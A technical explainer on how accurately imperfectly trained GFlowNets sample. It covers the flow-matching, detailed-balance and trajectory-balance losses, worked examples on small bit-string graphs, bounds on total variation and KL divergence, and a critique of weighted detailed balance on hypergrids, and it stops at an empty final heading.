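# How accurate an imperfectly trained GFlowNet is: correctness guarantees and generalization

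## What a GFlowNet is and what zero loss guarantees

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects one step at a time and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. The objects may be molecules assembled from fragments, DNA sequences, or graphs of cause and effect. The method's inventors proposed it in 2021 as a way to generate varied candidates for expensive experiments.

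The reward is a positive score that we can compute for any single finished object. There are usually far too many objects to sum all their rewards, and without that sum we can't convert a reward into a probability. The established alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one object to the next by small random changes and can take extremely long to cross from one high-reward region to another. A GFlowNet does the lengthy computation during training and afterwards produces each sample in one short run. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formal theory and explains when this approach helps. If the high-reward objects share some pattern, a network can guess where the unvisited ones lie, but if they are scattered at random, we shouldn't expect it to do much better than MCMC. The paper also describes a use in which accuracy matters a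 good deal, where the objects are hypotheses and the reward is a prior probability times a likelihood, so sampling in proportion to the reward means sampling from the Bayesian posterior.

### State graph, policies and flow

A small example is building three-bit strings from left to right, where each of the eight possible strings has a reward of 1. Building starts from the empty string, and each step appends a 0 or a 1. The strings and steps form the state graph, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are partial or finished objects and whose edges are the allowed building steps. Here the graph is a binary tree of depth 3, with 15 states and 14 edges. Its eight leaves are the terminal states, or finished objects, and a trajectory is a complete path from the empty string to one of them. This tree is a simple case of the regular trees with equal rewards for which *When Do GFlowNets Learn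 the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) and *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) derive some of their results.

The target distribution gives each finished object x the probability R(x)/Z*, where R(x) is its reward and Z* is the sum of all rewards. In the tree, Z* is 8 and every string has probability 1/8.

Flow is unnormalized probability mass, usually pictured as water. Eight units enter at the empty string, four go to each child, two to each grandchild, and one to each leaf, which matches the leaf's reward. The forward policy, P_F, gives the probability of each possible next building step. It equals the flow along an edge divided by the flow through the state that the edge leaves, so every choice in the tree has probability 1/2 (4/8, then 2/4, then 1/2). Following the forward policy from the start produces samples.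 The backward policy, P_B, gives the probability of each step that could have led to a state. It equals the flow along an edge divided by the flow through the state that the edge enters. In a tree each state has a single parent, so the backward policy is always 1.

In most applications, the graph is not a tree. Suppose the builder may fill in the three bits in any order. The finished objects are the same eight strings, but each now has six trajectories leading to it, and the graph has 27 states, 54 edges and 48 trajectories. If all orders are equally likely, each trajectory carries a flow of 1/6, so the six trajectories to a string add up to its reward of 1. The state in which only the first bit is filled, with a 0, lies on eight trajectories and so has a flow of 8/6. The four strings reachable from it have a total reward of 4, but they also receive flow by other routes. If each state's flow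 equaled the total reward reachable from it, the same reward would be counted several times. The backward policy avoids this by dividing each string's reward among the routes to it.

The designer is free to choose that division. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, note that each choice of backward policy determines a unique flow matching the rewards, and with it a unique forward policy. Two common choices are to treat all parents of a state as equally likely and to learn the backward policy along with the forward one. In their experiments on a 64-by-64 grid, training converged much faster with the learned backward policy, perhaps because the network then had many correct solutions instead of one.

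### Three ways to measure imbalance

During training, a network's outputs may not form a consistent flow. Training therefore compares two estimates of the same quantity, one computed forwards from the start and the other backwards from the reward, and reduces the difference between them. The log-imbalance is the logarithm of their ratio, and the loss is its square, so both are zero when the estimates agree. The three standard losses differ in where they compare the estimates.

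| Loss | Compared at | Forward flow | Backward flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching (FM) | each state s′ except the start | sum of the flows on edges into s′ | sum of the flows on edges out of s′, or R(x) if s′ is a finished object x |
| Detailed balance (DB) | each edge s → s′ | F(s) · P_F(s → s′) | F(s′) · P_B(s → s′), with R(x) for F(s′) if s′ is a finished object x |
| Trajectory balance (TB) | each trajectory τ ending in x | Z · P_F(τ) | R(x) · P_B(τ) |

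F(s) is the network's estimate of the flow through a state, and Z is its estimate of the total flow. P_F(τ) and P_B(τ) are the products of the step probabilities along the trajectory. FM needs only edge flows, which determine both policies, but it has to add up every edge into a state. DB avoids these sums but needs a separate output for state flows. TB learns the single number Z instead of state flows. The logarithm keeps flows near the start of a large graph, which can be many orders of magnitude larger than flows near the end, from dominating the training.

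Suppose a network is correct on the eight-leaf tree except at the first step, where it chooses 0 with probability 0.6. Under FM, the state "0" receives 4.8 units and sends out 4, a log-imbalance of log 1.2, or 0.182. The state "1" receives 3.2 and sends out 4, a log-imbalance of log 0.8, or −0.223. The other twelve states balance. Under DB, the same two log-imbalances appear on the two edges that leave the start, and the other twelve edges balance. Under TB, all eight trajectories are imbalanced, with a log-imbalance of 0.182 for the four that begin with 0 and −0.223 for the four that begin with 1. The average squared log-imbalance for this same sampler is therefore about 0.006 under FM and DB but about 0.042 under TB, seven times as large.

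Loss values from different papers are also hard to compare because conventions differ. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, multiply all three losses by one half, while Whitammer and colleagues and Lei and colleagues omit this factor. For DB, Whitammer and colleagues sum the edge terms along a trajectory, whereas da Silva and colleagues divide that sum by the number of edges. Some implementations also add a small constant to both flows, which makes the loss less sensitive to very small flows and avoids division by zero.

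### The zero-loss theorem

Suppose every reward is positive. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the TB loss is zero on every trajectory, the forward policy produces each object x with probability exactly R(x)/Z*. Conversely, they proved that if a flow delivers R(x) to every x, its forward policy, backward policy and total give zero loss on every trajectory.

To prove the first part, we fix an object x. Zero loss means that Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ) for each trajectory τ that ends in x. We sum this equation over all such trajectories. On the left, the probabilities P_F(τ) sum to P(x), the total probability that the sampler produces x. On the right, the probabilities P_B(τ) sum to 1, because a walk that starts at x and steps backwards according to P_B must end at the starting state, since the graph has no cycles and only the starting state has no parent. So Z · P(x) = R(x). Summing over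 all objects gives Z = Z*, so the learned total is also correct, and P(x) = R(x)/Z*.

In the version of the tree where bits can be set in any order, each of the 48 trajectories has forward probability 1/6 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/48 and backward probability 1/3 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/6. The balance equation holds because 8 · 1/48 = 1 · 1/6. Six trajectories lead to each string, so each string has probability 6/48 = 1/8.

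The DB version follows from the TB version. Multiplying the DB equations along a trajectory cancels every intermediate state flow, because each appears once on each side, and leaves the TB equation with F at the starting state as Z. Bengio and colleagues prove the FM and DB results directly by showing that numbers that balance at every state (FM) or on every edge (DB) determine exactly one flow whose next step depends only on the current state. *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to objects with continuous parts, such as the torsion angles of a molecule. The extension requires that the builder can reach every state from the start and that the number of steps has an upper limit, both of which hold automatically on a finite graph.

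Nobody computes the loss on every trajectory of a large graph. Training instead minimizes the average loss over states, edges or trajectories drawn from a training distribution. The theorem still holds if this distribution gives every trajectory a positive probability. The loss is a square and never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero on every trajectory. The trajectories can come from the network's own forward policy, a more exploratory variant or an old data set, provided that none has probability zero. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) also states explicitly that the network must be able to represent a correct flow, since otherwise its loss cannot be zero.

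The condition on the training distribution is easy to violate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a data set that contains only objects with reward 1. A network can fit this data set perfectly by sampling all objects with equal probability, including the many objects outside the data set that should be very improbable. The same problem can occur in the tree. If the training trajectories reach only the four strings that begin with 0, and the network gives each of these its correct probability of 1/8, with Z = 8, the TB loss on those trajectories is zero. The loss doesn't constrain how the network divides the remaining half of the probability among the four strings that begin with 1, so it might give them 0.47, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The guarantee therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the training distribution reaches the places where sampler and target disagree.

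### Two distances from the target

When balance is not exact, the sampler's distribution P differs from the target distribution π. The total variation distance (TV) measures this difference as half the sum, over all objects x, of the absolute difference between P(x) and π(x). TV is also the largest error in the probability of any event, where an event is any set of objects. The event with the largest error is the set of all objects that the sampler produces too often. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total excess on these objects equals the total shortfall on the others, and each is half the sum of absolute differences. For the network that starts with 0 too often, the probability of every string is off by 0.025, and TV is 0.1. The event with the largest error is "the string begins with 0", which has probability 0.5 under the target and 0.6 under the sampler. The probability of any other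 event is off by at most 0.1, and so is the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

TV limits absolute errors, which may be a weak constraint on rare events. If one hypothesis in a posterior has probability 0.001, a sampler that omits it and scales up the others in proportion has a TV of exactly 0.001. That sampler is excellent by most standards, but it never produces a hypothesis that should appear on average once in a thousand draws. The omission would be hard to detect from a thousand samples, because a perfect sampler would also miss the hypothesis in about 37 percent of batches that size.

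The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is more sensitive to omissions than TV. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P(x)/Q(x) over objects drawn from P, and it is infinite if P can produce an object that Q cannot. KL depends on the order of P and Q. In the example with the missing hypothesis, KL from sampler to target is only about 0.001, but KL from target to sampler is infinite. The symmetric KL is the sum of the two directions, so it is finite only if neither distribution leaves out anything that the other contains. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026) lists among its standard facts, TV is at most the square root of half the KL in either direction. For the network with the faulty first step, KL from sampler to target is 0.0201, so TV is at most 0.1003, and its true value is 0.1.

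A sampler can miss a hypothesis in practice even when the symmetric KL is small. If a hypothesis should have a probability of one in a thousand but the sampler gives it one in a billion, the symmetric KL is about 0.014. A million draws would almost certainly not include that hypothesis.

### Why the loss stays above zero

Real training runs do not meet the theorem's conditions. In one experiment by Whitammer and colleagues, the objects were strings of 120 bits, of which there are about 10³⁶, and training consisted of 50,000 iterations with 16 trajectories each. Even if no trajectory had repeated, training would have covered fewer than one string in 10³⁰, and the loss on the rest depended on how well the network generalized. The network may also be unable to represent the right flow. Da Silva and colleagues construct target distributions over graphs from which samplers built on common graph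 neural networks cannot sample correctly, however long they train. Hu and colleagues point out that optimization may also stop where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. The training distribution usually shifts as the policy changes, which changes the average loss being minimized. If the network trains only on its own samples, it will seldom generate an object whose probability it has set far too low, so the error there will seldom enter the loss. Adding exploration does not always fix this, because according to *Avoid What You Know* (2026), a policy that mixes in random steps can keep sampling a region the network already fits well while the network misrepresents other regions of high probability.

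## Theory: how an error at one step reaches the sampled distribution

A network trained with detailed balance has a log-imbalance on every edge, but users care about the probability of each finished object. A short identity relates the two, and most results on imperfect GFlowNets start from it. Hu and colleagues derive it for all three standard losses.

### The log-ratio identity

A trajectory τ runs from the starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to a finished object x. The sampler generates τ with probability P_F(τ). We could also generate τ backward, by drawing x from the target distribution π and then following the backward policy to s₀, which happens with probability π(x) · P_B(τ). The sampler is exact if the two probabilities are equal for every trajectory, so their ratio measures the sampler's error.

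Let h be the DB log-imbalance of an edge. When we add up h along the trajectory, the flows through the intermediate states cancel, as in the proof of the zero-loss theorem. This leaves

Σ h = log F(s₀) + log P_F(τ) − log R(x) − log P_B(τ).

Since π(x) = R(x)/Z*, we can rearrange this as

log [P_F(τ) / (π(x) · P_B(τ))] = Σ h + log [Z* / F(s₀)].

The last term is the same for every trajectory, and its value is fixed by the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The sampled distribution is wrong only when Σ h differs between trajectories, because a Σ h that is the same for all of them affects only the network's estimate of the total flow.

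In the FM version, the sum runs over the log-imbalances of all states on the trajectory except the start. The forward policy divides an edge's flow by the total flow out of the state the edge leaves, and the backward policy divides the same flow by the total flow into the state the edge enters. The edge flows cancel in the ratio of the two policies, so each state after the start contributes the logarithm of its inflow over its outflow. The constant is the logarithm of Z* over the total flow out of the start. TB has only one log-imbalance per trajectory, so its version has a single term plus the constant log(Z*/Z).

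For an object x, the ratio P(x)/π(x) equals Z*/F(s₀) times the average of exp(Σ h) over trajectories that the backward policy draws from x. An excess on one trajectory can therefore offset a shortfall on another, except in a tree, where only one trajectory leads to each object.

### Errors that cancel and errors that build up

Suppose a network on the eight-leaf tree always chooses 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so its samples are perfect, but it estimates the flow through the state "0" as 8 instead of 4. The edge into that state carries 4 units against an estimate of 8, a log-imbalance of −0.693. Each of the two edges out of it carries 8 · 1/2 = 4 units against an estimate of 2, a log-imbalance of +0.693. Every trajectory through "0" crosses the edge in and one of the edges out, so its log-imbalances sum to zero. The DB loss, which averages the squared log-imbalance over all 14 edges, is 0.103.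 That is about 17 times the loss of the network that starts with 0 too often, even though that network has a TV of 0.1 and this one has a TV of 0. The TB loss is zero here because it doesn't use state flows.

Errors can also build up over several steps. Suppose the state flows are correct but the policy chooses 0 with probability 0.55 at every step. Each 0 adds log 1.1 (0.095) to the sum and each 1 adds log 0.9 (−0.105). The string 000 has a total of 0.286, so its probability is 0.166 instead of 0.125. In strings that mix zeros and ones the errors partly cancel, so 001 has probability 0.136. The TV is 0.075, compared with 0.05 if only the first step has this bias. With strings of 100 bits, the same bias makes the all-zero string almost 14,000 times too probable, but the TV is only about 0.38, because nearly all strings mix zeros and ones and their errors partly cancel.

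How fast errors grow with the length of a trajectory therefore depends on whether they share a sign. To estimate how many training samples a GFlowNet needs, *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) assumes that the error in a trajectory's flow grows with the square root of its length L, as a sum of weakly correlated errors would. At the other extreme, the paper proves an upper bound on the squared flow error that contains the factor (1 + γ)^L, where γ is a positive constant. This exponential factor is consistent with the additive identity, because errors that add in logarithms multiply in the flows. Neither result applies directly to standard training, since the paper defines the losses with plain differences or ratios instead of squared log-ratios. The square-root assumption also seems optimistic for a neural network, which uses the same weights at every step and may repeat the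 same mistake.

Log-errors also add up when a new sampler learns from an old one. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita, 2024) updates a posterior as data arrive, and bounds the new sampler's error by its own training error plus its predecessor's error.

### Extra flow in a balanced network

In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues work out what a single fault does to the samples. They start from a perfectly balanced network with total flow F and send an extra amount of flow, d, through one chosen child state. The excess may spread over the states below that child in any way. All other flows stay as they were, and the forward policy follows the new flows. If D is the set of finished objects below the child, then

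d/(F + d) · (1 − π(D)) ≤ TV ≤ d/(F + d) · (1 − smallest π(x) in D).

Here π(D) is the total target probability of the objects in D. The first version of the result, for regular trees with equal rewards, is a special case. With g children per state and h levels of building steps, the two factors in brackets become 1 − 1/g for a child of the root and 1 − 1/g^h.

The bounds come from treating the faulty sampler as a mixture. A fraction F/(F + d) of its samples follows the target, and the rest, d/(F + d), follows the distribution of the excess. TV is therefore d/(F + d) times the distance between the excess distribution and the target. That distance is smallest, at 1 − π(D), if the excess spreads over D in proportion to the target, and largest if all the excess goes to the least probable object in D.

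On the eight-leaf tree, F is 8. The table compares the same fault at three depths in two cases. In the first, the fault adds one unit of flow. In the second, it adds enough flow to create a local log-imbalance of 0.1, and the excess spreads evenly over the leaves below.

| Where the excess enters | Correct flow there | TV with d = 1 | TV with a log-imbalance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the root | 4 | 0.056 to 0.097 | 0.025 |
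| Grandchild of the root | 2 | 0.083 to 0.097 | 0.019 |
| Leaf | 1 | 0.097 | 0.011 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that imbalances near the root can do more damage than those near the leaves. The table supports this only if we measure errors relative to the flow they affect. One extra unit of flow does at least as much harm at a leaf as anywhere else, because all of it goes to a single object. A log-imbalance of 0.1 does more harm near the root because it adds 0.42 units there and only 0.11 at a leaf. For a small log-imbalance at a state with target probability p below it, TV is roughly the log-imbalance times p(1 − p). In a tree with a million equal leaves, a log-imbalance of 0.1 at one leaf changes TV by about one ten-millionth.

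However, such a tree also has a million leaves where an error could occur. On the eight-leaf tree, choosing 0 with probability 0.55 at the first step gives a TV of 0.05. The same bias at one of the four states before the last step gives 0.0125, and at all four it gives 0.05. So the first decision matters as much as the four last decisions combined. Training on trajectories from the sampler partly accounts for this, since every trajectory includes the first decision and only about a quarter include any particular last decision.

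The depth at which an error appears in the loss can also be misleading. In the construction on a tree, the state flows change together with the policy, so the inner edges stay balanced and the mismatch appears only on edges into leaves. With one extra unit of flow below "0", spread evenly, four of these edges have a log-imbalance of log 1.25, or 0.223. If the estimated flow through "0" instead stays at 4, with the same policy and the same total of 9, the only imbalanced edge is the one from the start to "0", again with 0.223. The two networks produce identical samples, and the log-imbalances have the same sum along each trajectory, but the DB loss comes from edges at opposite ends of the tree.

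In graphs with several routes to each object, the effect of an error at a state depends on the flow through that state as well as on the objects below it. When the builder may fill in the three bits in any order, the state in which only the first bit is filled, with a 0, has a flow of 8/6. A log-imbalance of 0.1 there, spread evenly, gives a TV of about 0.009. In the tree, the same imbalance at the state with the same four strings below it gives 0.025. The effect is smaller in the any-order graph because only two of the six routes to each of these strings pass through the state.

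Hu and colleagues point out that the theorem is a sensitivity result for this particular perturbation and doesn't bound the error that goes with an arbitrary training loss. A trained network usually has imbalances of both signs throughout the graph, and these can cancel or build up in ways the construction leaves out. The construction also only adds flow, so it doesn't directly describe a network that gives too little flow to a good region. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the quantities in the bounds exactly for realistic problems.

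### A loss weighted by the number of descendants

Da Silva and colleagues used this analysis to motivate a new loss, weighted detailed balance. It replaces DB's plain average over a trajectory's edges with a weighted average, where each edge's weight is one divided by the number of finished objects reachable from the state that edge enters. All the weights are positive, so zero loss everywhere still guarantees correct sampling.

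On the eight-leaf tree, the three steps of a trajectory lead to states with four, two and one reachable leaves. The normalized weights of these steps are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The weights are far more uneven in larger problems. One test problem was to choose 16 elements out of 32. About 300 million sets remain reachable after the first choice, and the last choice receives about 94 percent of the weight.

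These weights are larger for steps near the leaves, which is odd if errors near the root do more harm. They were meant to keep any group of steps from dominating the loss. In the paper's experiments, the first few steps accounted for most of the DB loss early in training, especially when building sets and phylogenetic trees (family trees of species). The paper presents these measurements as support for its theory, but the size of the loss at a step doesn't measure how much that step distorts the samples. A better argument for the weights is that learning the last steps first gives the earlier steps something reliable to match. The reward enters the DB equations only at the last step, and each earlier step has to match a flow estimate that is still being learned.

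The experiments compared weighted DB with plain DB, TB and a loss on partial trajectories. On sets and on phylogenetic trees of seven species, TV fell faster with weighted DB than with plain DB. The two did about equally well on sequences of up to 12 letters and on a 12-by-12 hypergrid, a standard test problem in which the builder starts in one corner of a grid, moves one cell at a time and may stop in any cell. The researchers also tried other weights on sets and sequences. Dividing by the square root of the number of reachable objects worked about as well, while multiplying by that number, which favors the first steps, slowed training considerably. So the experiments support giving more weight to the last steps, but the perturbation theorem doesn't explain why this helps, and the researchers call the weighting heuristic.

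### The same loss on a larger grid

Lei and colleagues later included weighted DB among the baselines for their training method, and it did very badly on hypergrids. On a four-dimensional grid with a side of 16 (65,536 cells), weighted DB had an L1 error of 1.883 and plain DB 0.277, with almost no variation between five runs. The L1 error is twice the TV, so it can't exceed 2. With the 100,000 samples used for the measurement, even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.2, so plain DB was close to the best possible result. With a side of 32, weighted DB had an error of 1.926 and plain DB 0.674.

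The network trained with weighted DB, which scored 1.883, may have collapsed onto one corner of the grid. Nearly all the reward in this problem lies near the grid's 16 corners, and each corner region holds about 6 percent of the target probability. A sampler that is perfect within one corner region and never visits the others would therefore score about 1.88. Picking cells uniformly at random would score about 1.83, slightly better than the trained network. The collapse is inferred from the score, because Lei and colleagues show samples from networks trained with DB, FM and TB but not with weighted DB.

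The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | da Silva and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 dimensions, side 12 | 4 dimensions, sides 16 and 32 |
| Cells | 144 | 65,536 and 1,048,576 |
| Training trajectories | 1,000,000 | 960,000 for side 32 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Hidden layers | 2 of 128 units | 2 of 256 units |

The larger grid was probably harder because of its size. The 12-by-12 grid had about 7,000 training trajectories per cell, while the grid of side 32 had fewer than one. A sharper contrast between good and bad cells doesn't explain the difficulty, because the lowest reward was 0.001 on both the 12-by-12 grid and the grid of side 16. The weights also differed. Da Silva and colleagues give the number of cells reachable from a cell (a, b) as (11 − a)(11 − b) + 1, but the correct count is (12 − a)(12 − b). For the cell (11, 0), their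 formula gives 1 instead of 12, so their weights on moves along the far edges of the grid were larger than intended.

Poor exploration may explain the failure, since a network that has settled on one corner seldom samples the others. Lei and colleagues suggest that plain DB does well on hypergrids because it learns slowly and so explores for longer, and that the weights speed up learning. In their test on RNA sequences, which included random exploration, weighted DB found about 2,500 high-reward sequences during training, compared with about 2,000 for plain DB. Other methods failed similarly on the hypergrids. TB and FM both scored 1.875 on the grid of side 32, exactly the score for covering one of 16 equal regions, and one variant of their own method scored 1.885 on the grid of side 16.

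The weights may also have contributed directly. After the first move on the four-dimensional grid of side 16, 61,440 cells are still reachable, compared with 132 on the small grid. The decision to stop always has weight 1, so the early moves, which largely determine which corner the builder reaches, hardly affect the loss. But small early weights can't be the whole explanation, because they were even smaller in the set problem, where weighted DB did well. The reward for a set depended on a sum of separate scores for its elements, so there were no isolated regions to miss. Training weighted DB on the large grid with trajectories that reach all 16 corners would help separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports such a run.

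## Theory: how far off the sampler can be for a given loss

A sampler can have a loss very close to zero even if it almost always samples from one high-reward region and misses the others. The smallest example has two finished objects, A and B, each with half the total reward and reached by a single trajectory. A trained network produces B with probability 0.000001 and A otherwise, so its TV is almost exactly 0.5. Its estimate of the total flow, Z, is half the true total, Z*.

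Under TB, the log-imbalance of A's trajectory is log(Z · P(A)/R(A)). Z and R(A) both equal half of Z*, so this is log 0.999999, or about −0.000001. For B it is log 0.000001, or −13.8, and its square is 191. But the sampler produces B only once in a million draws, so the expected TB loss on its own trajectories is about 0.0002. The network that starts with 0 too often on the eight-leaf tree has a TB loss about 200 times as large, although its TV is only 0.1.

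The measured loss would usually be even smaller, because a set of 10,000 trajectories has a 99 percent chance of not containing B, and the average loss over a set without B is 10⁻¹². Even a set of 800,000 trajectories, the number Whitammer and colleagues used in their 120-bit experiment, would have about a 45 percent chance of not containing B.

The loss is so low because the error in Z offsets the error in the probability of A. If we fixed Z at its true value, the log-imbalance of A's trajectory would be log 2, because the sampler produces A twice as often as it should, and the expected loss would be 0.48. But we don't know the true value during training, so we fit Z to the sampled trajectories, and for this policy the best fit on the sampler's own trajectories is almost exactly Z*/2. Estimating Z afresh from each batch doesn't help. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) describes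 a common version that estimates log Z by averaging the log-reward minus the log-probability over the batch, and a batch of A's gives Z*/2 again.

Further training on the sampler's own trajectories does little to bring B back. Fawkes and Hartford explain that the average gradient of the squared log-ratio on these trajectories is proportional to the gradient of the KL from sampler to target. That KL is only 0.69 here, whereas the KL from target to sampler is 6.2. Minimizing the KL from sampler to target tends to concentrate a sampler on a few modes (separate high-reward regions). Fawkes and Hartford also derive losses for other divergences. On hypergrids, the losses based on the Hellinger distance and on the KL from target to sampler found more modes than TB did.

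Any valid bound on the sampler's error must account for this two-object network. The known bounds do so by requiring a small loss on every trajectory, including a penalty for poor coverage, or assuming Z* is known.

### If the loss is small everywhere

Lei and colleagues prove that if the TB loss is at most c² on every trajectory, then

TV ≤ 1 − exp(−2c).

The premise means that every log-imbalance lies between −c and c. For a trajectory τ that ends in x, this gives

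e^(−c) ≤ Z · P_F(τ) / [R(x) · P_B(τ)] ≤ e^c.

The upper limit is equivalent to Z · P_F(τ) ≤ e^c · R(x) · P_B(τ). Summing both sides over all trajectories gives Z ≤ e^c · Z*. The lower limit gives P_F(τ) ≥ e^(−c) · R(x) · P_B(τ)/Z, and replacing Z by its largest possible value gives P_F(τ) ≥ e^(−2c) · π(x) · P_B(τ). Summing over the trajectories that end in x gives P(x) ≥ e^(−2c) · π(x), so the sampler gives every object at least a fraction e^(−2c) of its correct probability. TV equals 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all objects of the smaller of P(x) and π(x). This overlap is at least e^(−2c), so TV is at most 1 − e^(−2c).

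With c = 0.1, the bound is 0.18. For DB and FM, c limits the log-imbalance of a single edge or state. Up to L of these imbalances can add up along a trajectory, where L is the maximum trajectory length, so the bound becomes 1 − exp(−2Lc). With c = 0.1 and L = 20, it is 0.98, which rules out almost nothing.

The TB bound is looser than it needs to be, because the proof combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Z can reach e^c · Z* only if every trajectory has a log-imbalance of exactly c, and then the sampler is perfect. Going a step beyond the theorem, we can use the same premise to show that

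TV ≤ tanh(c/2) = (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1).

By the log-ratio identity, P_F(τ) / (π(x) · P_B(τ)) equals Z*/Z times the exponential of the log-imbalance. P(x)/π(x) is an average of such ratios, so for every object it lies between a and b = a · e^(2c) for some a. The average of P(x)/π(x) over the target distribution must be 1. Under these constraints, TV is largest when P(x)/π(x) takes only the values a and b, and it then equals (1 − a)(b − 1)/(b − a). This is largest at a = e^(−c), where it equals tanh(c/2).

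For c = 0.1, this bound is 0.05 instead of 0.18. No smaller bound can hold for every problem. For example, if two objects have target probabilities of 0.475 and 0.525 and the sampler swaps them, then with the correct Z the log-imbalances are 0.1 and −0.1, and TV is 0.05.

The argument uses only the gap D between the largest and smallest log-imbalance, and it shows that TV is at most tanh(D/4). This sharper bound is useful when the policy is good but Z is not. For example, a network with a perfect policy and a Z ten times too large has a TB loss of 5.3 on every trajectory. The bound 1 − exp(−2c) is then 0.99, but D is zero, so the sharper bound gives the correct TV of 0.

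For DB the sharper bound is tanh(Lc/2), which is 0.76 in the example with 20 steps. An error that large can occur. Suppose the first step chooses between two objects with target probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, and 19 forced steps follow. If the sampler swaps the two probabilities, TV is 0.76. The estimated state flows can still shrink by about 10 percent per step on the way to the first object and grow by about 10 percent per step on the way to the second. Every edge then has a log-imbalance of 0.1 or −0.1, so the DB loss is only 0.01 even when training covers every edge. The TB loss is 4 on both trajectories.

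The two-object network has a log-imbalance of −13.8, so its uniform bound is 1 to within rounding, which is correct but uninformative, as it should be for a network with such a bad trajectory. In practice, nobody knows the largest loss on a graph with 10³⁶ objects, so Lei and colleagues also offer a certificate that uses a random sample from both the sampler and the target instead of every trajectory.

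### If the loss is small on average

Training lowers an average loss, not the largest one. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that uses this average, taken under any training distribution μ. The bound covers all three standard losses, which are averaged over states for FM, edges for DB and trajectories for TB.

For each item o, let v_F(o) be the probability that a trajectory from the sampler contains o. Let v_B(o) be the probability that a trajectory contains o if we draw an object from the target and walk backward from it. The occupancy factor K is the sum of |v_F(o) − v_B(o)| over all items. Dividing these differences by K gives a probability distribution, ν, that is concentrated where sampler and target disagree. The coverage ratio, C, is the largest value of ν(o)/μ(o). It is large if training rarely visits an item on which the two disagree, and infinite if training never visits it. The theorem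 states that

symmetric KL ≤ K · √(2 · C · loss).

The loss here includes Hu and colleagues' factor of one half. Without it, the 2 disappears.

The proof compares complete trajectories. Write Q(τ) for the backward probability π(x) · P_B(τ). Forgetting how an object was built can't increase a KL divergence, so the symmetric KL between the distributions of objects is at most the one between P_F and Q, which is

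Σ over τ of [P_F(τ) − Q(τ)] · log [P_F(τ)/Q(τ)].

By the log-ratio identity, the logarithm is the sum of the log-imbalances h along τ plus a constant. The constant drops out because P_F and Q both sum to 1, so their differences sum to zero. This is why the theorem doesn't require a correct Z. Collecting the terms that belong to each item leaves

Σ over o of [v_F(o) − v_B(o)] · h(o).

Taking absolute values, we find that this is at most K times the average of |h| under ν. That average is at most the square root of the average of h² under ν. Since ν(o) is at most C · μ(o) for every item o, the average of h² under ν is at most C times the average under μ. The average under μ is the training loss without its factor of one half.

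Suppose the network on the eight-leaf tree that starts with 0 too often trains on its own trajectories. Under TB, the expected squared log-imbalance is 0.040, K is 0.2 and C is 1.25, so the bound is 0.045, close to the true symmetric KL of 0.041. DB treats each of a trajectory's three edges separately, so K triples to 0.6, while the average squared log-imbalance falls to a third because only the first edge is out of balance. The bound rises to 0.077. In general, the DB and FM bounds get looser as trajectories get longer, because K can grow up to the sum of the average trajectory lengths under the sampler and under the target, whereas for TB it never exceeds 2.

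The occupancy factor also accounts for errors that cancel. The network that overestimates the flow through the state "0" but has a perfect policy has a DB loss of 0.103. Its forward and backward trajectories have the same distribution, so K is zero and the theorem correctly gives a symmetric KL of zero. By contrast, the uniform DB bound on TV for this network is 0.98.

For the two-object network, K is almost exactly 1, and ν gives each object probability one half. If training uses the sampler's own trajectories, B has a training probability of one in a million, so C is 500,000. Multiplying C by the expected squared log-imbalance of 0.00019 gives 95, and the square root is 9.8. This bound is reasonably close to the true symmetric KL of 6.9, but only because the large coverage ratio offsets the small loss.

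Better coverage would make the loss more informative. Suppose we replace 1 percent of the training trajectories with random ones, half of which end in B. The expected squared log-imbalance rises from 0.0002 to about 0.95, while C falls from 500,000 to about 100. The bound stays at 9.8 because the sampler hasn't changed, but the problem now shows up in the loss. This works so well only because there are two objects. In a large graph, random steps may almost never reach the missing region.

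The bound depends on Z, even though the samples don't. If we fix Z at Z* and train on the sampler's own trajectories, the loss rises to 0.48 and the bound to 490. A constant shift in the log-imbalance cancels in the exact formula but not in the squared loss.

The theorem also concerns the exact expected loss, not a loss measured on a sample. For the two-object network, the measured loss would likely be 10⁻¹². Putting that value and the correct coverage ratio into the formula gives a bound of 0.0007 on a quantity whose true value is 6.9. The coverage ratio is no easier to obtain than the exact loss, because computing it requires knowing where the target puts its probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ν can't be obtained in practice. Their result therefore mainly explains when a small loss is informative.

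For TB, a small extension turns it into a bound on TV. K is then twice the TV between the two trajectory distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the symmetric KL between these distributions is at least four times the square of that TV. Combining both facts with the proof above gives

TV ≤ ½ · √(C · expected squared log-imbalance).

With good coverage, TV is at most proportional to the typical size of a log-imbalance. For the network with the faulty first step, the formula gives a bound of 0.11, and the true TV is 0.1. For the two-object network it gives 4.9, which is vacuous because TV cannot exceed 1.

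### If the total reward is known

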